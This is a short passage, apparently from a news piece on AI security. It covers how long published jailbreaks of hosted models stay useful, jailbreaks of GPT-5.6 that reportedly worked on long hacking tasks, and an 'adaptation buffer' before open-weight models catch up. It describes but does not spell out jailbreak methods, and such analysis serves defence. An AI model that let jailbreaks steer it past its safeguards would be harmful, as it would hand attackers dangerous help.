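If a published jailbreak works for a weekend, thousands of people may use it before the developer fixes it, and the fix cannot take back the answers they got. This matters most when an attacker needs only one answer. A long attack on a computer network, by contrast, requires the jailbreak to keep working through hundreds of steps, any of which may trigger the filters. Anthropic said in June that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of Fable 5 on complex, realistic hacking tasks. But some of the jailbreaks that the British institute found in GPT-5.6 did work on long tasks, so a task's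 length alone is not a reliable protection.

Even a perfect defence of the leading hosted models would only delay attackers, because other developers eventually build models with the same abilities and some publish the weights. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can use the new abilities to fix weaknesses before attackers get those abilities cheaply.
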